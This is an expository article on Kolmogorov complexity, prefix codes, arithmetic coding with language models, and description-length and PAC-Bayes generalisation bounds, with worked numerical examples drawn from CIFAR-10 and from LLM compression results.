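# Kolmogorov complexity, generalisation bounds and the preference of language models for simple sequences

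## What generalisation, probability and description length mean

Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. According to one family of mathematical results, a trained model that can be compressed into a short description will, with high probability, do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. The ideal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. In 2024 researchers computed the first useful generalisation guarantees of this kind for language models, which predict text one piece at a time. Separate experiments test whether language models give higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones.

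### Training loss and expected loss

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters or weights, until its loss is small on a fixed set of examples. The loss is a score of the model's mistakes. For a model that sorts pictures into classes, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples.

Users of a model care about a different number, the expected loss, which is the average loss over everything the source of the data could produce, weighted by how likely each example is. Nobody has a complete description of the source, so nobody can compute this average, and practitioners estimate it on a test set kept out of training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the underlying assumption that training examples and new examples are independent draws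 from the same distribution.

The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. A model with a small gap can still perform badly. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training pictures and new ones, so its gap is close to zero.

If we fix a model before collecting any data, its average loss on the data is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, and the estimate becomes more accurate with more examples. Training breaks this because it uses the data to choose, from an enormous number of candidates, a model with low loss on those particular examples. Part of that low loss may come from accidents of the sample, and this creates the gap between training loss and expected loss. The more freely training can choose, the more accidents it can fit, so a theory of generalisation needs some measure of that freedom.

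### From probabilities to code lengths

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a sequence probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, the sequence has probability 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits. The tokens contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits respectively. Someone with the same model could reconstruct the sequence from a six-bit message.

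A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, called its codeword. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the symbols 1 to 4. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, which can be split into codewords from left to right in only one way. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives a code that is not prefix-free, with 0 for a, 10 for b and 01 for c. Here 0 is the beginning of 01, and the string 010 could mean either ab or ca.

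A prefix-free code can have only a few short codewords, because each one rules out many longer ones. If the code contains the word 0, no other word can start with 0, which rules out half of all longer strings. A word of length *l* rules out a fraction 2⁻ˡ of longer strings, and the fractions for all the words in a code cannot add up to more than 1. This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies it can be achieved by some prefix-free code. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 in the example above reach the limit exactly, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

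Probabilities obey the same rule, since they too must add up to 1. Hence the correspondence that Grünwald labels the most important observation of his tutorial. For any probability distribution P there is a prefix-free code that spends −log₂ P(x) bits on x, rounded up to a whole number. Conversely, any prefix-free code defines a set of weights, 2 to the minus codeword length, that behave as probabilities. (They may add up to less than 1, which does no harm.)

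Because short descriptions are scarce, no code can shorten every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, so a code can save more than k bits on fewer than one string in 2ᵏ. Saving more than 20 bits, for example, is possible for less than one string in a million. This limit applies to a code fixed before seeing the string. Afterwards, anyone can devise a code that gives that string the codeword 1, which proves nothing about the string. The same caution applies to codes for describing models.

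### Arithmetic coding

Coding each token separately would waste bits, because a token with probability 0.9 ideally takes about 0.15 bits but a codeword takes at least one. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, avoids this waste by encoding the whole sequence as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works with a language model. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and so on to the end.

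In the three-token example, suppose the first token is assigned the lower half of the interval, from 0 to 1/2. The second token, with probability 1/4, is assigned the second quarter of that half, from 1/8 to 1/4. If the third is assigned the last eighth of that quarter, the final interval runs from 15/64 to 16/64. Its width, 1/64, is the probability of the sequence. Every binary fraction that starts 0.001111 lies inside it, so the six bits 001111 are enough to encode the sequence. The decoder runs the same model, rebuilds the same divisions and finds which pieces contain the number.

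Intervals rarely line up with binary fractions this neatly. In general, arithmetic coding needs at most −log₂ p + 2 bits for a sequence of probability p (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*). The overhead is at most two bits for the whole sequence, regardless of its length.

A good predictor therefore makes a good compressor. Turning a compressor into a good predictor is harder. Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip as a predictor by checking how much each possible continuation lengthened the compressed file, and its completions of half-finished images were much noisier than a language model's. Mazor and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove that a compressor converts into an equally good next-token predictor if it preserves order, meaning that its codewords sort in the same order as its inputs. Arithmetic coding preserves order,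 but compressors in general need not. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, some compressors achieve the best possible average length on data that no efficient predictor can predict well. So although a code length always defines a probability, finding the matching next-token probabilities may be infeasible.

### Bits per token

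Dividing the code length of a sequence by its number of tokens gives the standard loss for language models:

$$\text{bits per token}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The three-token example scores 2 bits per token. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) and some other papers call this quantity bits per dimension. Training a language model minimises it, up to a constant factor if the software uses natural logarithms. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens scores log₂ V, or about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. A bound on the expected loss is vacuous if it is no lower than this, because it may be true but gives no information about the model.

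Moving from images to text adds a complication because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues handle this by treating each document as one example, with its average bits per token as the loss.

Bits per token also depends on how a model's vocabulary splits the text. To compare models with different vocabularies, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) divides the code length by the size of the raw text. It scores 80 models on documents from July 2026, chosen because the models were less likely to have trained on such recent text. Gemma-4-31B's code length for news articles is 7.46% of their raw size, or roughly 0.6 bits per eight-bit byte. The figure is 9.17% for English fiction and 4.15% for Python code. Figures like these are close to direct estimates of expected loss on each kind of text.

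The decoder also needs the model, so the full description includes the model's weights as well as the compressed text. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, against 32.3% for gzip. Adding the weights at two bytes each brought the total to 1408.9%, about fourteen times the size of the original text. The model is therefore a poor way to compress one gigabyte, but its size is fixed and would become a negligible share of the total over a large enough body of text.

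### Why counting parameters fails

Counting parameters is the obvious way to measure how freely training can choose, but the count explains little. Classical theory encouraged its use because the capacity of a class of neural networks, roughly its ability to fit any labels, grows with the number of weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The researchers replaced every training label with a random one and trained a standard image network with 1,649,402 parameters, using the same settings as for the original labels.

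On the random labels, the network reached 100% accuracy in training and 9.78% on test pictures, which is chance. The same network, trained the same way on the true labels, also reached 100% in training but 85.75% on test pictures. The gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true labels, although the number of parameters was the same. A bound that depends only on the architecture has to cover both cases, so it cannot be lower than about 90 points, which is too loose to be useful for the network that learned the real task.

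The network was also far from its limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 pictures, with 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the network had.

These large networks plainly did generalise. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and an informative bound has to use something else, such as the particular weights that training found or how far they compress. A small parameter count can also be misleading. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but infinite capacity, because varying α can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

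Description length does better here because it is a property of the individual trained model. Anyone who has the pictures and a network that fits the random labels can recover all 50,000 labels. Each label is a random choice among ten classes and carries log₂ 10 bits, so the network must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. By the counting argument above, almost no random labelling has a description much shorter than that, so neither does a network that reproduces one. This lower bound does not apply to a network that fits the true labels, because those follow from the pictures in a regular way. Whether such a network has a shorter description has to be measured, and the size of the raw weight files does not help, because it is the same in both cases.

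### The complexity of a model and the complexity of its sequences

So far "description" has meant a description of the model. The sequences that a model produces can also be described, and the two kinds of description are often confused. Whether a model has a short description bears on its generalisation gap, but it does not determine whether the sequences the model favours have short descriptions, or vice versa.

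A model's complexity doesn't determine the complexity of the strings it prints. A two-line program that prints random bits forever is about as simple as a model can be. It gives probability 1/2 to each next bit and 2⁻ⁿ to every string of n bits, and nearly all the strings it prints are incompressible. A network with billions of arbitrary weights can print only zeros if its last layer ignores them, though a one-line program would behave the same way. A model whose behaviour is complex can also print only simple strings. For example, a model could print a run of zeros and then stop, choosing the length of the run from a table of a million arbitrary probabilities. No short program reproduces that table, so the model is complex in its behaviour as well as its file size, but each run can be described briefly by its length.

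There is a link between the two quantities, and it takes a third number, the probability of the sequence, to state it. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity. For any computable distribution P, Grünwald and Vitányi show that

$$K(x)\le -\log_2 P(x)+K(P)+c$$

where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language. The reason is that one can always describe x by describing the model and then giving the arithmetic code for x under that model. If the model is simple and gives x a high probability, x must be simple. The program that prints random bits escapes because every long string has a tiny probability under it, and the table of run lengths escapes because the inequality is only a ceiling. A model can also put all its probability on one long incompressible string, but then the model is at least about as complex as the string.

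The ceiling is very high for a language model of realistic size. The weights of Llama 2 7B take up 112 billion bits at two bytes each, while an uncompressed page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits. Unless the model has a description millions of times shorter than its weight file, the inequality puts no useful limit on how complex a page the model may favour.

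## Kolmogorov complexity and why it cannot be computed

The length of a page in bits depends on the code, so Llama 2 and gzip give different lengths. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of this dependence by allowing every method of description that a computer can carry out and taking the shortest result.

Choose a general-purpose programming language and write its programs as strings of bits. Let U(p) stand for whatever program p prints before it stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

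$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently between 1964 and 1966. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff started from induction, Kolmogorov from information and Chaitin from randomness.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that takes a billion years is as good a description as one of the same length that takes a second. Kolmogorov (1968) calls this an important disadvantage in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 paper, because some objects may have short programs that take absurdly long to run.

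### Zeros, pi and coin flips

A very short program, "print 0 a million times", can produce a string of a million zeros. The number one million takes 20 bits in binary, and the rest of the program stays the same however many zeros it prints. A run of n zeros therefore has a complexity of at most about log₂ n plus a constant.

The first million decimal digits of pi look random, and storing them digit by digit takes about 3.3 million bits, at log₂ 10 bits each. But a program of a few hundred characters can compute pi to any number of places, so the Kolmogorov complexity of those digits is at most a few thousand bits.

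For a record of a million coin flips, usually no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it. Such a program exists for every string, so K(x) is never more than the length of x plus a constant.

The receiver of a description often already has related information. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. Kolmogorov's example starts from a table of random digits and replaces each digit with the last digit of its square. A short program can produce the new table from the original, so the complexity of the new table given the original is a small constant. Recovering the original from the new table takes more information, because a 4 could have come from 2 or 8, and 1, 6 and 9 also have two possible sources each. Only 0 and 5 have a single source. Eight digits in ten therefore need one extra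 bit, so the original table takes about 0.8 bits per digit given the new one, against 3.3 bits without it.

### Changing the language

The definition mentions a programming language, and a different language gives different numbers. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_A(x)-K_B(x)|\le c$$

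The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that reads and runs programs in another. If an interpreter for B written in A is i bits long, then putting it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that prints x and has length K_B(x) + i. So K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) + i for every x. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same bound with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own decompressor.

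The theory includes only languages that accept an interpreter followed by its data without inflating the data. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives an example that fails this condition, an ordinary language modified so that every program must be written out twice in a row. The new language can still compute everything the old one could, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference.

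### Most strings are incompressible

A programming language is a code, so the earlier counting argument applies to it. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs have n − k bits or fewer, so if coin flips choose a string x of n bits, then

$$\Pr[K(x)\le n-k]<\frac{2^{\,n-k+1}}{2^{\,n}}=2^{\,1-k}$$

For k = 20 the limit is 2⁻¹⁹, or one in 524,288. If a coin is tossed a million times, the odds are better than 500,000 to 1 that no program of 999,980 bits or fewer prints the result. The limit does not depend on the length n, so the same odds apply to a thousand tosses and programs of 980 bits or fewer. They also apply to any programming language, provided it is chosen before the tosses.

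Complexity can thus mark a single string as random-looking, which probability theory does not do. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) points out that 100 heads in a row is exactly as likely as any other sequence of 100 fair coin tosses. A long incompressible string, by contrast, cannot have any regularity that a program could check for and use to shorten its description. A palindrome of n bits has a complexity of at most about n/2, because a program can store half of it and print the mirror image. A string of n bits in which at most a third are zeros has a complexity of at most about 0.92n, because there are few enough such strings that a program can identify each one by a shorter number.

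### No program computes K

One might try to compute K(x) by running all programs, shortest first, until one prints x. The trouble is that some programs run for ever, and by Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem no general method can identify them. That defeats one approach. The proof that every approach fails is a version of Berry's paradox, which Bédard states with the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has 19 syllables, so it describes the number that it declares indescribable. With programs in place of English phrases, the paradox becomes a proof by contradiction:

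1. Suppose that some program computes K(x) for every string x.
2. Build a search program around it. The search goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, prints the first one whose complexity is greater than N, and stops. It always succeeds, because there are only finitely many programs of N bits or fewer, and so only finitely many strings of complexity N or less.
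3. Measure the search program. The part that computes K and the part that runs the loop take some number of bits, d, that does not depend on N. Writing N itself takes about log₂ N bits. The total is about d + log₂ N.
4. The search program prints the string it found, so that string has complexity of at most about d + log₂ N. But the search chose it for having complexity greater than N. For large N these cannot both be true.

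Suppose d is a million bits and N is two million. Writing N takes 21 bits. A program of about 1,000,021 bits would then print a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print.

Shen applies the same argument to programs that compute only lower bounds on K. If those bounds rose without limit, the search in step 2 could use them instead of exact values and reach the same contradiction, so every computable lower bound stays below some fixed constant. Vitányi proves that no program can give correct values for an infinite set of strings while giving no output for the rest. A table can hold the correct values for finitely many strings, once someone has found them.

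### Lower bounds that nobody can prove

Chaitin applied this argument to mathematical proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a program to list every theorem that follows from them. The argument assumes that all these theorems are true. A program can go through them until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than N", then print that x. This program needs about log₂ N bits, plus a constant that covers the axioms and rules. For large N this is far fewer than N bits, so if the program found such a theorem, it would print a string that no program that short can print. Every formal system whose theorems are all true therefore has a constant L above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any string.

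A consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above some limit L. Shen roughly estimates that L is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of system and language. If a coin is tossed a million times, the probability that the resulting string has complexity of 100,000 or less is below 2 to the power −899,999. Yet on Shen's estimate, neither ordinary arithmetic nor set theory can prove that this particular string has complexity above 100,000.

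Chaitin also interpreted the constant as a measure of a theory's power, since it is at most the complexity of the theory plus a fixed term. Panu Raatikainen objected that the constant depends heavily on the programming language, and that for any fixed theory one can choose a language that makes it zero. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept the mathematics but reply that such languages are very unnatural, and that no mathematical model excludes every pathological case. The dispute is about what the constant means, since a ceiling exists in each of these languages.

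A trained network is also a string of bits, so the ceiling on provable complexity applies to it. Someone who compresses a network to ten million bits cannot prove, by examining the file, that it has no description of one million bits. The floor of about 166,000 bits for a network that has memorised random labels is unaffected because it is a probabilistic result. It depends on how the researchers drew the labels and holds for almost all draws, but it proves nothing about any particular network.

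### Upper bounds remain available

The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and the following procedure eventually finds the shortest such program. In round t, it runs every program of up to n + c bits for t steps, where n is the length of x and c is the constant overhead of a program that contains x. It then records the length of the shortest program that has printed x so far. This length never increases, and after finitely many rounds it equals K(x).

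We cannot in general tell when the estimate has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. If a test could tell us, K would be computable. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* likewise states that exhibiting a program gives an upper bound, but that there is in general no way to certify that the program is the shortest. A generous time limit does not help, since Vitányi shows that for any number of rounds and any tolerated error, the estimate is too high by more than that error for infinitely many strings. Researchers can compute a fairly short list of candidates that is sure to contain a description whose length is within a constant of the shortest, but they cannot tell in general which candidate it is.

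The procedure is also infeasible in practice, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This variant is computable, but finding it by search is still far too slow. In practice, people use a compressor instead, and the combined length of the compressed file and the decompressor gives an upper bound on K.

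How close the bound is to K depends on the data. A file compressor works by exploiting repetition and uneven frequencies. The digits of pi show neither, so it uses about 3.3 bits per digit, which for a million digits is a thousand times more than necessary. Vitányi and Rudi Cilibrasi assume that natural data contain few hidden rules like the one that generates pi, so that a good compressor comes near K. This is plausible for text, but it can't be checked in general because K is uncomputable.

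### Prefix complexity and the universal prior

In the definition so far, something outside the program has to mark where it ends. Prefix complexity repairs this by admitting only languages whose valid programs form a prefix-free code, so that the computer knows from the program itself when it has read the last bit. The Kraft inequality then gives

$$\sum_x 2^{-K(x)}\le 1$$

The repair makes programs slightly longer, because a program that contains a string of n bits must now include the string's length first. In Shen's method, the program gives the length in binary with every bit doubled, then the marker 01, then the string. For a string of a million bits, the length takes 20 binary digits, so the overhead is 42 bits. In general, prefix complexity exceeds plain complexity by at most about twice the logarithm of the plain complexity. The proofs of invariance, incompressibility and uncomputability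 also work for prefix complexity, which K denotes from here on.

Prefix-free programs make it possible to pick a program at random. Toss a coin for each bit that the computer reads, until it has read a complete program. A program of l bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The probability that the computer prints x and stops is the sum over all programs that print x:

$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

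This is the universal prior. Its values add up to less than 1, because some sequences of tosses never lead to a program that stops. Solomonoff devised a version of it for predicting how a sequence continues. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) defines that version as the probability that the output starts with x.

The shortest program for x alone contributes 2 to the power −K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. Levin's coding theorem shows that K(x) and −log₂ m(x) differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x, so m(x) can be larger only by a constant factor. For example, if x has 2⁵⁰ programs of exactly 150 bits, together they contribute 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to its probability, as much as a single program of 100 bits would. By the theorem, x must then also have a program of at most 100 bits plus the constant.

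The proof constructs the missing short program. It runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total, for each string, of the probability found so far. Whenever a string's total passes a new power of 1/2, the string gets a new codeword of matching length. Each new codeword is at least one bit shorter than the string's previous one, so the sum of 2^(−length) over all its codewords is at most a few times the string's final probability. Shen shows that making each codeword two bits longer is enough to satisfy the Kraft inequality. To decode a codeword, a program repeats the same run until that codeword is assigned, then prints the string that received it. The decoding program has a fixed length, which is included in the constant.

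The distribution m is called "universal" because, for any computable probability distribution P, m(x) is at least P(x) times a positive factor of about 2 to the power −K(P), for every x. This holds because random tosses may spell out a program for P and then draw x from it. Taking logarithms and applying the coding theorem gives the earlier inequality relating a model to its outputs, K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + c.

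### The additive constant

Every result above holds up to a constant, and for short strings the constant can be larger than all the other terms. Most people would call the ten-bit string 0000000000 simpler than 0110100111. We can change an ordinary programming language so that the one-bit program 0 prints 0110100111, and any program that starts with 1 runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program. The invariance theorem still holds for the new language, but 0110100111 now has complexity 1, the lowest of all the strings, and the complexity of every other string has risen by one bit.

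This kind of construction works for any string, so each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings is the simplest in some language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity (2008)* describes it, along with a machine built so that a run of zeros is more complex than any other string of its length.

Two programming languages can rank the ten-bit strings in completely different orders without violating the invariance theorem, even if neither was designed to favour particular strings. An interpreter between ordinary languages can easily take hundreds of bits, while a ten-bit string needs only ten bits plus a small overhead. "Simple" therefore has no language-independent meaning at this length. Kolmogorov recognised this in 1965, when he called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100.

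Some researchers have tried to get round the problem by experiment. They run very large numbers of small Turing machines, count how often each short string comes out, use the frequencies to estimate the universal prior, and convert them to complexities with the coding theorem. Vitányi objects that the theorem's hidden constant is much larger than 100 bits, because it includes the whole decoding program, while the estimated complexities are below about 20. He calls the method suggestive but unprovable as it stands. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy (2016)*, which comes from the experimental side, accepts that the constant can be arbitrarily large but argues that its behaviour across different machines can still be studied. Agreement among many machines would be evidence that a ranking is robust, but the ranking would still not follow from the theorem. Anyone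 claiming that a short string is simple therefore has to say by what standard, whether a particular machine or a computable measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The usual reply is that the constant stops mattering for long objects. Kolmogorov expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* is effectively a definite number. In his department's experiments, people guessed how literary texts continued, and the results put the complexity of such text at no more than about 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. At one bit per character, a novel of three million characters has a complexity of three million bits, and a difference of 300 bits is 0.01% of that.

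The reply works well for neural networks whose descriptions run to millions of bits. It fails for much of what a language model writes, since a ten-word sentence of about 60 characters comes to only about 60 bits at one bit per character. Even for long strings, the reply applies only to the size of K, not to comparisons between strings. If two novels differ in complexity by 50 bits, changing the programming language may change which one is more complex. In the universal prior, a change of 100 bits in K multiplies or divides a string's probability by about 10³⁰.

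Much also depends on what "reasonable" means. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, who defend Kolmogorov's position, acknowledge that *War and Peace* has complexity zero in some languages. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of reference machine one of the outstanding problems of the field, and shows that it amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding machines as strings. It is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, but the argument still appeals to intuition. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts for related reasons that the universal prior provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

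*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction (2022)* adds that the standard defences of the universal prior cannot be used together. Defenders say the prior's dependence on the choice of language is harmless because predictions made with different languages converge in the long run. They also say it doesn't matter that the prior cannot be computed, because computable approximations will do. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the universal prior, so anyone who relies on one gives up that convergence.

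## How a short description limits a model's error on new data

Generalisation bounds work with any prefix-free code for models, as long as someone fixes the code before seeing the training data. The bounds therefore do not require the universal prior. The proof combines a standard inequality about averages with the Kraft inequality.

### One model fixed in advance

Take a classifier h whose loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let R(h) be its expected error and R̂(h) its error on n examples, drawn independently from the same source. If we choose h before drawing the examples, R̂(h) behaves like the proportion of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that such a proportion rarely strays far from its expected value:

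$$\Pr\big[R(h)\ge \hat R(h)+t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for t gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, t is 0.0068, so at most one sample in a hundred will understate the expected error by 0.7 percentage points or more. The 1% describes the procedure over many possible samples. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that it takes a further step of reasoning to get from this to a probability about one particular model after the examples are in.

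A trained model breaks the condition, because training uses the examples to choose h. Suppose a million classifiers answer 20 yes/no questions at random. Each has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting all 20 right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 61%. If we pick that one, its training error is zero, but its expected error on new questions is still 50%.

### Sharing out the failure probability

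The remedy is a guarantee that holds for every candidate at once, and so for whichever one training picks. Give each model h a share P(h) of the failure probability, with shares that add up to at most 1. Then allow each model its own margin t(h), just wide enough for its share:

$$e^{-2n\,t(h)^2}=P(h)\,\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t(h)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

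The probability that at least one model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most δ. This step, the union bound, works whether or not the failures are related. Lotfi and colleagues prove their bound for language models in the same way. They note that the list of candidates is finite for any real network because a computer stores each weight to a limited precision.

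A model with a smaller share gets a wider margin, but the margin grows slowly as the share shrinks. Cutting a share by a factor of a million adds only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the top of the fraction. For the million random classifiers, equal shares give a margin of 0.68 on 20 questions. The classifier that made no mistakes by luck therefore has an upper bound of 68% on its expected error, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

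### From shares to bits

A prefix-free code supplies the shares. If the code describes h in L(h) bits, the Kraft inequality says that the numbers 2 to the power −L(h) add up to at most 1, so we can set P(h) equal to them. Then ln(1/P(h)) is L(h) ln 2, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h,

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here is the added term for δ = 0.01:

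| Description length | 50,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.6 | 0.59 |
| 100 megabytes | 74 | 17 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a 100-megabyte description gives a vacuous bound at both sample sizes. Bringing the added term down to 1 would take about 277 million examples. A description of 8,000 bits is tiny for a neural network, yet at 50,000 examples the bound is still 24 points above the training error. Halving the added term takes four times as many examples or a description about a quarter as long.

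The network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe, so with 50,000 examples the added term is at least 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for this network, which is consistent with its 90% error on new pictures.

A model with no training errors at all gets a better guarantee. If its expected error were above ε, it would answer n independent examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Sharing out δ as before gives

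$$R(h)\le \frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}$$

This bound has no square root, so for an 8,000-bit description the ceiling on error is 0.11 with 50,000 examples and 0.006 with a million. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 1987 under the name Occam's razor. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira write in their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that a short hypothesis that fits the observed labels "is unlikely to generalise poorly".

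If L(h) is the length of the shortest possible description of each model, it equals the Kolmogorov complexity K(h), and the shares become the universal prior. K(h) is uncomputable, so an upper bound must replace it, which raises the ceiling on the error but keeps it valid. In practice, the formula uses a compressed size, C(h), plus a small addition for marking where the description ends.

### Choosing among 100 million models

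The same formula settles a practical worry. Developers often compare many models on one validation set, a collection of examples kept out of training, and keep the best. With enough attempts, the winner might merely suit those particular examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, imagine a developer with 100 million candidates and 20,000 validation examples. If the candidates exist before anyone looks at the validation set, we can simply number them. Each gets a share of one in 100 million, equivalent to a description of 26.6 bits, however large the networks are. For δ = 0.01 the margin is

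$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^{8}+\ln 100}{2\times 20{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{23.03}{40{,}000}}\approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues print 3.4%, which is the result of dividing by n where their own formula has 2n. The correction strengthens their argument. A single candidate would have a margin of 1.1 points, so searching through 100 million costs only 1.3 points more, and squaring the number of candidates to 10¹⁶ would raise the margin only to 3.2.

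Goldblum and colleagues use this calculation to explain why years of competition on the same image benchmarks led to little overfitting to their test sets. But researchers who read the scores and then design a new model are adding to the list of models after seeing results from the test data. To cover them, the count would have to include every model they might have built in response to any other set of scores.

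*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends the test-set bound for reporting a classifier's accuracy. Bounds computed from training data, such as those based on a short description of the whole network, are useful for suggesting how learning algorithms should work. They can also help explain why a model generalises, whereas a test score shows only that it did.

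### Distributions over models

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from single models to probability distributions over models. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and David McAllester introduced these bounds in the late 1990s. Before seeing the data, one fixes a distribution P over models, the prior. Afterwards one may choose any other distribution Q, the posterior, and make each prediction with a model drawn at random from Q. A common form of the bound holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

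$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R(h)\le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

E is the average over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models and measures how much Q differs from the prior. If Q puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is the same as the earlier one except for the term ln(2√n), which is only 6.1 for 50,000 examples. In *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Seldin (2025) therefore calls the single-model bound "the little brother of PAC-Bayes".

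The gain comes when many models do about equally well. Suppose that the prior gives 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ models equal probability, so that naming one takes 8,000 bits, and that 2³⁰⁰⁰ of them fit the data. Spreading Q evenly over the models that fit gives a divergence of 5,000 bits, which lowers the added term for 50,000 examples from 0.24 to 0.19. By the bits-back argument, cited in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the 5,000 bits are also a true message length. The sender can choose any of the 2³⁰⁰⁰ acceptable models and can use that choice to carry 3,000 bits of another message. The receiver can work out which models were acceptable and so recover those bits, leaving 5,000 bits for the model itself.

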